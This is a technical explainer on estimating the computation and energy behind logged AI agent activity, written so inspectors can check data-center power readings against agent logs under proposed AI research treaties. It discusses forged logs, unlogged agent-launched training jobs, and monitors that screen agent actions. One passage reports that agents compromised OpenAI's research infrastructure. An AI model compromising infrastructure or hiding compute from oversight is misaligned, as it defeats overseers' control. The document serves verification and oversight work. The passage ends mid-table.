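# Estimating the computation and energy behind logged AI agent activity

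## From an agent's log to a power meter: the problem and the basic terms

An AI agent is a program that works at a task by repeatedly calling a language model and using tools between calls to open files, execute code or search the web. The software that runs the agent normally logs which model it called, when, and how much text went in and came out. The model runs on specialised chips in a data center, and a meter on the supply line can record how much electricity they draw. Estimating that energy from the amount of text in the log takes a chain of conversions, each with its own formula and error.

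Companies can use this estimate for purposes such as pricing and capacity planning, but inspection is a more demanding use. Suppose several states agreed to limit automated AI research, meaning research that AI agents carry out with little human help. An inspector might then have a data center's agent log and power meter readings, and would need to know whether they are consistent. If the logged work accounts for only half of the electricity, the rest may have gone to fans and idle chips, or to work that nobody logged.

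### Who proposes such checks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of computation). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) builds on that draft and catalogs 28 ways to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Two of them would supply the inspector's two records. Under one, organizations would keep auditable records, including records of their computing workloads, and hand them over on request. Under the other, monitors would use signals such as power draw to classify what declared chips are doing. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes force,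 in which case agents' logs would matter more than scientists' notebooks.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), a group led by the research organization RAND, give the most detailed treatment of metering in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. One layer uses sensors outside the chips, including power meters, to estimate total computing and compare it with the sum of the declared uses, a method they call compute accounting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had outlined a similar scheme, in which a data center keeps a registry of chip activity and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*,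 point out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether anyone can verify it.

The subject became more urgent in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded with a long list of preparatory measures and put metering data center power draw first among the relevant verification technologies. Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot system, also names power monitors among the supporting tools in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

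*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places power monitoring among the mechanisms that can be deployed now, while an on-chip counter that adds up FLOPs still needs research. IFP considers none of the verification technologies mature and puts the field at barely 50 people worldwide. Both judgments can be right, because a power meter is easy to install but its readings are hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to calculate a chip's rate of computation from its power draw, since a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its arithmetic capacity, depending on the workload. Predicting a physical signature, such as power, from a known workload and known hardware is the task an agent log poses, and they list it as an open research problem.

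Logs can also be forged, but that problem comes second, because no one can tell a doctored log from an ordinary estimating error without first knowing how closely a truthful log predicts the hardware's work.

### Tokens, calls and sessions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model call is a single request in which the model takes input tokens and produces output tokens. An agent session is one agent's run at a task and may contain dozens or hundreds of calls.

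A language model keeps no memory between calls, so agent software typically resends the whole transcript with each call in a session, adding the latest tool results at the end. If every exchange adds 2,000 tokens, the tenth call has 20,000 input tokens, and the ten calls together have 110,000, although the transcript contains only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. After twenty calls the total is 420,000. *Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026), which models the energy of agents in telecommunication networks, finds that token volume grows faster than the number of steps for this reason. A raw sum of the input tokens in a log can therefore greatly overstate the computation, because much of it is repeated text that the hardware may have processed only once.

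### How a transformer answers a call

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size. Each layer then processes the tokens in two steps. In the attention step, the layer computes three shorter lists from each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it and blends their values according to how well each key matches. This lets a word late in a file depend on a definition near the top. In the second step, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplication by large tables of learned numbers, called weights or parameters.

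A model answers a call in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and every new token needs its own pass through all the layers because it depends on the one before.

Serving software keeps the keys and values of the entire context in memory, in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each decode step. The cache starts with the keys and values of the input tokens and grows by one entry per layer with each token the model writes. The chip must read the whole cache again for every new token, so it reads more data per output token as the context gets longer.

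Two refinements matter for agents: prefix caching and grouped-query attention. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache after a call ends, so prefill can skip the repeated part when the next call opens with the same transcript. Providers report the skipped tokens as cached input tokens. These tokens still count as context, and decode still has to read their keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a change to the model itself. In the original transformer, attention runs in many parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In most recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache in proportion.

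### Chips, operations and joules

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are used for AI because they run thousands of arithmetic units in parallel. These units can hold very little data themselves, so the GPU stores the weights and the KV cache in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and sends them to the arithmetic units for each calculation that uses them.

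A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying a table of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*mnk* FLOPs, so the dimensions of a transformer's tables determine how many FLOPs it uses. FLOPs measure the amount of work, and FLOPs per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed. The difference matters legally because an agreement can set its threshold in either unit, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes.

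Energy and power are related in the same way. Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate of using it, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 500 watts for ten seconds uses 5,000 joules. Utilities bill electricity in kilowatt-hours, each of which is 3.6 million joules.

A GPU spends energy on both arithmetic and moving data, and the two phases of a call use these differently. In prefill, one reading of the weights serves thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic units stay busy and calculation speed is the limit. Decode is limited by memory, because the arithmetic units are largely idle while weights and cache are read in. Fortuna and colleagues, drawing on earlier measurements, put decode at 77% to 91% of inference time. A FLOP count alone would therefore miss much of what happens in decode, so an energy estimate must also track memory traffic.

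The traffic is quite predictable. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) compared the memory reads predicted from a model's dimensions with the reads measured on Nvidia GH200 chips. When the stored history grew from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the extra reads were 0.998 to 1.000 times the predicted extra cache traffic in two of the models tested.

### A running example

The same example illustrates every conversion. It is a typical coding-agent request to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model and type of request to show how an agent's long context changes energy use.

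| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | about 8 billion |
| Layers | 32 |
| Hidden size | 4,096 |
| Key-value heads per query head | 1/4 |
| Size of each stored number | 16 bits (2 bytes) |
| Input tokens | 68,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 63,000 |
| Input tokens left to prefill | 5,000 |
| Output tokens | 247 |

The request and the model are both stand-ins. The token counts are medians from the production traffic of a commercial coding agent. Each median was taken separately, so the request is plausible but may not match any single line of a real log.

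These few numbers already fix how much data the chip must handle. The weights take 8 billion × 2 bytes, or 16 gigabytes. For the KV cache, each token leaves one key and one value in every layer, and with one key-value head per four query heads each of these is 4,096 / 4 = 1,024 numbers long:

2 × 32 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token.

(This calculation adds a factor of 1/4 for grouped-query attention to the one that *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses for cache writes.) The cache for a context of 68,000 tokens therefore takes up about 8.9 gigabytes. If the request has the chip to itself, the chip must read the weights and the cache, about 25 gigabytes in all, for each of the 247 output tokens. Servers seldom give a request the chip to itself. Requests that share a pass share the reading of the weights, but each still needs its own cache.

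The example uses a small model because its dimensions are public, as is every figure in the upper half of the table. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly no longer publish such details. IFP points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in detail in 2020, a norm the industry has since dropped. Frontier models are also much larger, and some are probably built differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, and energy use depends on the size of that fraction. Fortuna and colleagues cite a model of this type with 30 billion parameters that used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary one with 32 billion. The example's method also applies to frontier models, but with different numbers. An inspector would need to get the architecture from the developer, presumably in confidence, or treat it as another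 unknown.

### The chain from log to meter

The first step of the estimate is to convert logged tokens into tokens processed. In the example, the chip had to prefill only 5,000 of the 68,000 input tokens, and it had to decode 247 tokens. If the log doesn't record cached tokens, this step alone can make the prefill count wrong by a factor of more than ten. A complete count must also allow for anything the log leaves out, such as the computation inside a tool run. This can be large for a research agent, since a single logged command may start a training experiment on other GPUs.

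Tokens processed then become FLOPs and memory traffic. This is the cleanest conversion, close to pure arithmetic once the architecture is known.

The next step is to convert FLOPs and bytes into chip energy, and the log is of little use for this. The energy depends on the chip, how many requests it was serving at once, its clock speed and the power it draws while idle. Baker and colleagues also consider the reverse conversion, from measured power to operations, by multiplying power by the chip's efficiency and summing over time. They concede that a power reading may give only a set of possible operation counts, because the count differs depending on whether the chip was training a model or answering requests. An estimator who starts from the log knows which of these the chip was doing, provided that the log is accurate.

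Chip energy must then be converted into metered energy, which depends on where the meter sits. Baker and colleagues observe that a few standard electricity meters can cover an entire data center, whereas metering each chip precisely may require redesigning the server and installing thousands of devices. Metering the whole data center is cheaper but measures chip energy less accurately, because the reading also includes processors, network switches and cooling, whose share must be estimated and subtracted.

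The errors in all these conversions combine into a prediction band, the range in which the metered value should fall if the log is complete and the estimate is sound. Reconciliation means checking whether it does. Suppose, for illustration, that a day's log predicts 100 kilowatt-hours and that the combined errors allow anything from 60 to 180. A reading of 400 would need an explanation, but a reading of 150 would give the inspector no grounds for suspicion, even if a third of that energy went to work missing from the log.

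## What an agent log records and what work it leaves out

Most of the numbers in an agent log come from the server that runs the model. At the end of a call, the server normally returns a short block of counts along with the text, and the agent software copies these usage counts into its log. Their names vary between providers, but four are common:

- Input tokens cover the whole request, including the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the transcript so far.
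- Cached input tokens are the part of the input that the server skipped thanks to prefix caching.
- Output tokens are everything the model wrote.
- Reasoning tokens are the part of the output in which the model works through the problem before answering. Providers often hide this text from customers but still charge for it.

The agent software adds the model's name and the times at which each call began and ended.

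Providers define token counts differently. OpenAI's interface includes cached tokens in the input total, so the running example would appear there as 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them cached. Anthropic's interface lists cached tokens separately, so the same request would appear as 5,000 new tokens plus 63,000 read from the cache. An estimator who applies Anthropic's definition to OpenAI's input total will treat all 68,000 tokens as new and overstate prefill by a factor of 13.6. The usual mistake with reasoning tokens is to add them to the output total, which normally includes them already.

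When a company hosts a published model itself, the serving engine, the program that runs the model on the chips, returns similar counts. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, reports input and output tokens by default, but cached tokens only if the operator turns that option on.

Reasoning can make up most of the output. Fortuna and colleagues cite a comparison in which Phi-4 wrote 378 tokens and its reasoning version wrote 6,780 on the same task. Energy use closely tracks the number of tokens written. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a server running Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 90 competition mathematics problems. With extended thinking, the model wrote 75% more tokens per problem and the server used 76% more energy. A log that counted only the visible answers would not show that increase.

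### Four levels of detail

Logs fall roughly into four levels, each of which adds fields to the one before.

| Level | What the log contains | What the estimator still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model calls | The size of every call |
| 2 | Plus input and output tokens | Which model answered, and how much input the server skipped |
| 3 | Plus cached tokens, reasoning tokens and the exact model | How busy the server was, and on which chips it ran |
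| 4 | Plus batch size, hardware and timing | Work that never enters the usage counts |

With level 1, the only available estimate is the number of calls multiplied by the energy of a typical call, and a typical call means little across different agents. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications with the same instruments, ranging from one that answers questions by looking up documents to one that works through machine-learning competitions. The 4,641 requests in their controlled experiments led to 64,924 model calls, an average of 14 per request, but a call that processes one retrieved page is very different from one that processes a day's accumulated transcript.

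Level 2 adds the number of tokens in each call. For the running example, it would show 68,000 tokens in and 247 out, but not that the server had skipped processing most of the input. It also doesn't identify the model, and a single application may use several. The deep-research agent that Chang and colleagues tested uses three. Energy use can differ widely between models. Fortuna and colleagues cite measurements in which a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters used about 18 times as much energy per token as the smallest, which has 1 billion. The "exact model" at level 3 therefore has to mean a particular version, including the number format of its weights. A product name isn't enough, because a provider can put a new model behind an old name.

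Agent software can't produce a level 4 log alone. The server groups requests from unrelated sessions into batches that change from one pass to the next, so only the server's operator has the batch size, which Fortuna and colleagues need to calculate the energy of a decoded token. A laboratory that runs its agents on its own servers could combine the agent and server records. One that buys model calls from an outside provider will normally stop at level 3, though the electricity for those calls doesn't go through its own meter either.

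The times at level 4 must be for individual calls, not whole sessions. In the production traces that Chang and colleagues collected, sessions often waited minutes or hours between steps, so a session's start and end times are a poor measure of how long any chip was busy.

Each level narrows the prediction band, but even level 4 covers only logged calls and describes them only through their usage counts.

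### Logged tokens and processed tokens

A processed token, as the term is used here, is one token passing once through all the layers of one model. The number of processed tokens determines the computation, and it can be smaller or larger than the number in the log. For a single call:

prefilled tokens = input − cached input + input processed again

decoded tokens = output + discarded drafts + samples not returned

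The running example has 68,247 logged tokens but only 5,247 processed tokens, calculated from the usage counts alone. Caching accounts for the entire difference. The other terms all increase the number of processed tokens, but the usage counts normally omit these terms.

Speculative decoding speeds up decode by getting several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small draft model, or a routine that copies likely text from earlier in the context, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process input. The server keeps the guesses before the first one that fails, adds one token from the main model and discards the rest, so the output tokens in the log include only those that were kept.

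If the draft has *k* tokens and each passes the check with probability *a*, independently of the others, one pass yields on average

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ = (1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *a*) tokens,

while the main model processes *k* + 1. Take drafts of four tokens and an acceptance probability of 0.8. Each pass then yields 3.36 tokens, so the 247 output tokens of the running example need about 73 passes and about 367 processed tokens, half as many again as the log shows. At a probability of 0.5 the figures are about 127 passes and 637 processed tokens. These probabilities are assumptions. The real one depends on the draft model and on how predictable the text is.

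With speculative decoding, a FLOP count based on logged output is too low. An estimate of memory traffic is too high, because the main model's weights are read from memory 73 or 127 times instead of 247. The FLOP error hardly matters for an agent, since even 390 extra decoded tokens are few beside 5,000 prefilled ones. The memory traffic estimate can be off by a factor of two or three during decoding, where memory traffic matters most. vLLM keeps server-wide running totals of drafted and accepted tokens, which an operator could add to a level 4 log.

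A server may have to process the same input again if it runs out of GPU memory. The KV cache of the running example takes up 8.9 gigabytes, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for the weights and at most seven such requests. Each cache grows as the model writes output, and a server that has accepted too many requests runs out of space. vLLM then usually drops the cache of one running request, puts the request back in the queue, and later prefills its input again along with any output already written. If this happened in the running example after 100 output tokens, the server might have to prefill as many as 68,100 tokens a second time, more than thirteen times the 5,000 in the log. The final usage counts would be the same as for an uninterrupted call. Operators have good reason to keep these interruptions rare because they waste time, and vLLM counts them.

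Eviction between calls is easier to deal with because its effect appears in a level 3 log. If the server drops a session's cache while the agent is running a tool, the next call reports fewer cached tokens.

Calls aborted by a time limit, a user interruption or a failed connection can leave almost no record. The usage counts usually arrive with the last piece of output, so the log may lack them for an interrupted call even though the server has completed the prefill and part of the decode. The code that sends requests also often retries failed ones automatically, and the agent software then logs several attempts as a single call. The number of retries is a poor measure of the lost work, because an overloaded server does almost no work on a request it rejects, whereas a call that times out just before the end uses nearly as much computation as a completed one. If 3% of calls failed that late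 and succeeded on the second attempt, the log would understate the work by about 3%.

Parallel sampling means generating several answers to the same input and choosing one. The server can prefill the input once but must decode every answer. When the customer requests the extra answers, the output count normally includes them all. If the service samples and selects internally, it may count only the answer it returns, so eight samples of 247 tokens each would appear as 247 output tokens instead of 1,976. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which majority voting over several answers increased energy use by amounts that varied with the task and model, with diminishing gains in accuracy.

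Helper models add calls of their own, which the log may not include. Chang and colleagues use the phrase "control-plane tax" for the tokens that agents devote to things other than the task, such as tool descriptions, raw tool results, safety checks and helper model calls. Tool descriptions and results are part of the main model's input, so the log already includes their tokens. A helper call appears only if the component that makes it writes to the same log. The log probably includes calls that summarize an overlong transcript, because the agent software makes them, but it probably omits a safety filter that the provider runs on each request.

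Safety checks can require a lot of computation that an agent log could omit entirely. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that every action an agent takes at Anthropic passes through an online monitor before execution. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. If the online monitor is a language model, it has to do its own prefill, because only the model that wrote a KV cache can use it. If it reads 2,000 tokens per decision, a billion decisions a month would require 2 trillion tokens of prefill. That would add 40% to the main model's prefill if every decision took one call like the running example. A smaller monitoring model would read the same tokens with less computation.

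### Tools that run on ordinary processors

Agents use tools between model calls. Fortuna and colleagues express the energy of an agent's whole task as the sum of the energy used by its model calls, tool runs, document retrieval and transmission between agents, multiplied by an allowance for system overhead. Transmission can be ignored, since it used less than 0.25% of the total in their calculations, even over mobile networks. They had no measurements for tool runs and treated that term analytically.

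Luo and colleagues ran an agent on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using a server with two GPUs and two central processors (CPUs). Shell commands (instructions to the operating system) made up 46.7% of the tool calls, file reads 25.0%, text searches 12.3% and edits 7.2%. Together, the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was working and about 150 watts while a tool ran.

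The paper attributes part of the steady CPU power to these commands, but its figures suggest that they added little. The CPUs averaged 333 watts during the programming tasks and drew 340 to 342 watts when the same server only answered chat prompts, without running tools. The GPUs averaged 785 watts over the tasks, close to the 800 watts they drew in busy phases, so the total wait between calls must have been short. On this server, CPU energy depended mainly on how long the machine was on, so an estimator could treat CPU power as a fixed overhead.

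That result comes from one agent at a time on one machine. An agent that compiles a large program or runs a long simulation would use far more CPU time, and a count of its tool calls wouldn't show it. Chang and colleagues found that latency differed by up to 32 times between tasks handled by the same component. In five of their ten applications, tools and environments took at least as much time as the model. Tools may also run on separate machines, so a meter on the GPU servers would miss energy that a meter on the whole facility would include.

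Some tool work happens outside the facility. A web search appears in the agent's log, but most of its computation takes place in the search company's data center. The number of searches can also be misleading. In one production search application, repeated queries made up 67.3% of all search calls. Chang and colleagues tried storing earlier results as an improvement, which removed 35.2% of the redundant calls.

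A fuller log is technically possible. The same group's measurement tools record the time, resource use and data movement of every tool call as well as every model call. In the group's controlled experiments, they recorded 118,274 tool calls, or 1.8 per model call.

### Experiments that agents launch

Unlike programming agents, research agents have tools that can start work on GPUs, and this difference outweighs all of the above. An agent that tests an idea about training has to train something, then run an evaluation to see whether the idea helped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which the model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything to confirm the results. The agent might need only a few thousand tokens to start the code, but the amount of computation that follows depends on the paper's experiments.

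Some of these experiments also call models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training program adjusts the model's weights based on how well each attempt went. Much of the computation therefore goes into generating tokens. Evaluations also consist mostly of generating answers. The agent's log records the command that started the job but not the tokens the job generates, which other software may or may not log.

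An estimator most needs to know how a research agent's computing divides between its own calls and its experiments, but published figures set only loose limits on that split. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum. In 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000, they recovered 97% of the task's performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

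That is $22.50 per agent-hour for model calls and experiments together. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the whole sum would pay for nine GPUs per agent. The experiments therefore used, on average, between almost none and nearly nine GPUs per agent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organization, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its available computing also grew a great deal in that time.

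The company doesn't publish how many GPUs those experiments used, but their cost can be roughly compared with that of the agents. At the assumed $2.50 an hour per GPU, a researcher whose agents launch one day-long experiment on ten GPUs spends $600 on it, as much as on the agents. The agents' hardware presumably costs less than that, since customer prices include a margin. Ten GPUs is a modest experiment at a frontier laboratory, so for many researchers the experiments probably cost more than the tokens, but this relies on an assumed price and a guess about typical experiment sizes.

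Token counts and experiments can also change independently. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that provided isolated environments for training, and its computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model. Over the following week, GPU allocation to models of that class fell another 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI presumably took these figures from records of which jobs held which GPUs. An agent log with only token counts contains no such records. OpenAI also cautions that even its agent usage metrics cover "most, but not all, usage".

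Anthropic has published a partial breakdown of its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it names compute allocation as one of three measurements it wants the public to have. According to Mint, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. To calculate the second share, Anthropic must already attribute computing to agents' research in some way. The same accounting could in principle also separate the agents' calls from the jobs they start, which would be more useful to an inspector than the safety share.

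### Thirty thousand agents

The same disclosure gives the best public indication of scale. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, 17 September 2026) reports Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. The figure covers only Anthropic's main internal platform, so the company's total may be higher.

Together with the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor checked that month, this amounts to a level 1 log of a whole laboratory. Thirty thousand agents running for 31 days make 22.3 million agent-hours. If all the decisions came from this platform, each agent made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. If every decision took one call like the running example, the month's log would record 68 trillion input tokens, of which the servers would have prefilled 5 trillion, and 247 billion output tokens. The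 true totals could easily be several times larger or smaller, because one call can lead to several tool runs, reasoning can greatly lengthen the output, and medians from one coding product may differ from Anthropic's averages.

The number of running agents is higher than the number using a GPU to generate text at any given moment. Luo and colleagues measured about 48 tokens per second when their server answered one reasoning request at a time. At that speed, 247 tokens take about five seconds, so an agent that makes a decision every 80 seconds spends about 6% of its time writing. Of 30,000 agents, roughly 2,000 would be writing at once, and the others would be waiting for tools, people or experiments. An agent that waits a day for a training run still counts as running, and it may be responsible for more electricity that day than at any other time.

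Suppose two agents finish sessions with identical token counts, each matching the average for a programming task measured by Luo and colleagues. Their server used 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours, per task. One agent edits some code, tests it and stops. The other does the same, but its last command submits a training job to the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The command returns a job number within a second or so, and the session ends.

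The job then runs for 24 hours on a server of the same type. If it draws 1,375 watts, as that server did under its heaviest chat load, it uses 33 kilowatt-hours, 40 times as much as the session that started it. A run on a hundred such servers would use 4,000 times as much as the session. These ratios are probably low, because the server handled one model request at a time during the programming tasks, and each session would have used less energy if many had shared the server.

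The two agents' model calls look the same even with all the fields of level 4. The difference is in the text of one shell command and the job number it returned. If the log keeps that text, an inspector can look up the number in the scheduler's records to find how many GPUs the job held and for how long. With only token counts, nothing in the log explains the 33 kilowatt-hours measured at the meter.

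## How many floating-point operations a token takes

The next step is to convert processed tokens into FLOPs, excluding the jobs that agents launch. The FLOPs per token can be calculated from the hidden size *d*, the number of layers *L*, the number of key-value heads per query head *R*, and the number of tokens in the context *C*. The running example has *d* = 4,096, *L* = 32, *R* = 1/4 and *C* = 68,000. The counts below are in GFLOP (billions of FLOPs) per token and PFLOP (millions of GFLOP) per request.

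### Multiplying by the weights

Multiplying two tables takes 2*mnk* FLOPs. A single token is a list of *k* numbers, so *m* is 1, and multiplying it by a table of *k* × *n* weights takes 2*kn* FLOPs. That is two FLOPs per weight, one multiplication and one addition.

Attention in each layer uses four tables of weights. The table that produces the query and the one that processes the blended result at the end of the step have *d* × *d* weights each, and multiplying by each takes 2*d*² FLOPs. The key and value tables have only *d* × *dR* weights each, because several query heads share one key-value head, and take 2*d*²*R* FLOPs each. Together the four take 4*d*²(1 + *R*) FLOPs.

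The feed-forward network comes next. In the textbook design, one table expands the token's list to 4*d* numbers and another shrinks it back to *d*, at a cost of 2 × 2 × *d* × 4*d* = 16*d*². Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues assume this design in their derivation, so their count for one token in one layer is

4*d*²(1 + *R*) + 16*d*² = 4*d*²(5 + *R*).

For the running example this gives 4 × 4,096² × 5.25 = 352 million FLOPs per layer, or 11.3 GFLOP for all 32 layers.

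That is too low for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different feed-forward network. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the gated design that Llama, DeepSeek and many other models use. Two tables expand the list, the chip multiplies the two results number by number, and a third table shrinks the product. Llama 3.1 8B expands the list to 14,336 numbers, which is 3.5*d*, so the network takes 2 × 3 × *d* × 3.5*d* = 21*d*² FLOPs. The attention tables add 5*d*², so a layer takes 26*d*², or 436 million FLOPs, and 32 layers take 14.0 GFLOP.

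After the last layer, one more table, the unembedding, turns the token's list into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. This step takes 2*Vd* FLOPs per token, where *V* is the vocabulary size (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so the unembedding adds 1.05 GFLOP and brings the total to 15.0 GFLOP.

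An estimator who knows only the parameter count can multiply it by 2, which gives 16 GFLOP for this model. That is about 7% too high because it includes the 525 million parameters of the input embedding table, which holds the starting list of numbers for every vocabulary entry. The chip only looks up one row of that table per token and multiplies nothing. The textbook formula is about 25% too low for this model.

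### Comparing a token with its context

Multiplying by the weights costs the same wherever a token stands in the text. Attention also compares the token with everything before it, and the cost of that grows with the context. Across all its heads a query has *d* numbers, so comparing it with one key takes 2*d* FLOPs and comparing it with *C* keys takes 2*dC*. Blending the *C* values according to the results takes another 2*dC*. Over *L* layers this adds 4*dLC*, which gives the general rule:

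FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 4 × *d* × *L* × *C*.

In the running example, 4*dL* is 524,288, so each context token adds about half a million FLOPs to every output token. At 68,000 context tokens, that adds 35.7 GFLOP. The weights add another 15.0 GFLOP, for a total of 50.7 GFLOP per output token. The parameter rule counts only the weights, so it gives less than a third of the total.

The rule leaves out some small operations, such as the softmax, which turns the comparison results into proportions that sum to one. With 32 heads, 32 layers and 68,000 tokens of context, the softmax handles about 70 million results per output token, and even ten operations on each would add only 0.7 GFLOP.

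The parameter rule works well for ordinary chat. According to Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, median prompts in conversational use are 750 to 1,050 tokens long, and at 1,000 tokens attention adds only half a GFLOP to the 15 from the parameter rule. Attention matches the parameter rule's count at about 28,600 tokens of context. How To Scale Your Model puts this crossover at eight times the hidden size, or 32,768 tokens for this model, because it assumes a wider feed-forward network and no shared key-value heads. Larger models usually have a larger hidden size, so their crossover comes at a longer context. At a hidden size of about 8,000, it is roughly 64,000 tokens, which the median coding-agent request still exceeds.

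### Prefill and the causal mask

Even in prefill, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from using the text it is supposed to predict. For *n* input tokens, the number of tokens attended to rises from 1 for the first token to *n* for the last. The average is about *n*/2, so attention takes 2*dLn*² FLOPs instead of 4*dLn*².

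For 68,000 uncached input tokens, that is 1.21 PFLOP, compared with 2.42 PFLOP without the halving. The weights add 0.95 PFLOP at 14.0 GFLOP per token, which excludes the unembedding because only the last input token needs it.

Published derivations disagree about the halving. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues count every pair of tokens in prefill, while *From Tokens to Watt-hours* counts half of them. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a Meta language model for code, also counts half. Its training formula of 6*dL* FLOPs per token of sequence length is three times the halved inference cost. The right choice depends on whether the software skips the forbidden pairs. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes a widely used method that divides the comparisons into blocks and skips the blocks that are entirely forbidden, about half of them for long inputs. The resulting speedup is 1.7 to 1.8 times, a little short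 of 2. If time is roughly proportional to operations, attention in the example would take 1.35 to 1.43 PFLOP, so the halved formula is slightly low but much closer than the full one.

### Why some estimates use six per parameter

Many estimates use 6 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 2, but 6 is the approximate figure for training. It goes back to the OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

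Training starts with the forward pass, in which the model processes the text as it would in inference, using 2 floating-point operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass then calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. How To Scale Your Model uses the chain rule of calculus to show that this takes two matrix products for each table of weights. One gives the effect of the weights on the error, and the other gives the effect of the table's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. Each takes as many operations as the matrix product in the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter for each token.

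EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the same split. It adds that training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, which can raise the forward pass from 2 operations per parameter to as many as 4. Training can therefore take up to 8 operations per parameter for each token.

The training jobs that research agents launch take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, before attention. For further training of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 48 GFLOP per token, so the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would allow about 2 trillion tokens. An inspector who used the inference figure of 2 FLOP per parameter would wrongly put the limit at about 6 trillion tokens.

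Inference has no backward pass, but *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, the energy estimator from July 2026, applies the factor of 6 to it and describes this as an accepted approximation for the forward pass. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues point out that the factor comes from an approximation for training. In the running example it gives 48 GFLOP per token for the weights, about three times the true figure. The estimator adjusts its memory terms to fit measured energy, which may hide part of the error in its energy predictions, but its FLOP counts are still too high.

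The 2020 paper also left out attention over the context, which was reasonable because its models used a context of only 1,024 tokens. It treated the context-dependent computation as small whenever the hidden size exceeds one-twelfth of the context length. For an agent's request of 68,000 tokens, one-twelfth is 5,667, which is more than the example model's hidden size of 4,096, so the request does not meet the paper's condition for omitting this computation.

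### The whole request

The table gives the FLOPs for the entire request without caching, 68,000 tokens of prefill and 247 of decode, under four ways of counting.

| How to count | Weights, per token (GFLOP) | Weights, whole request (PFLOP) | Attention, whole request (PFLOP) | Total (PFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual dimensions, masked attention | 15.0 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 2.2 |
| 2 per parameter, no attention | 16 | 1.09 | – | 1.1 |
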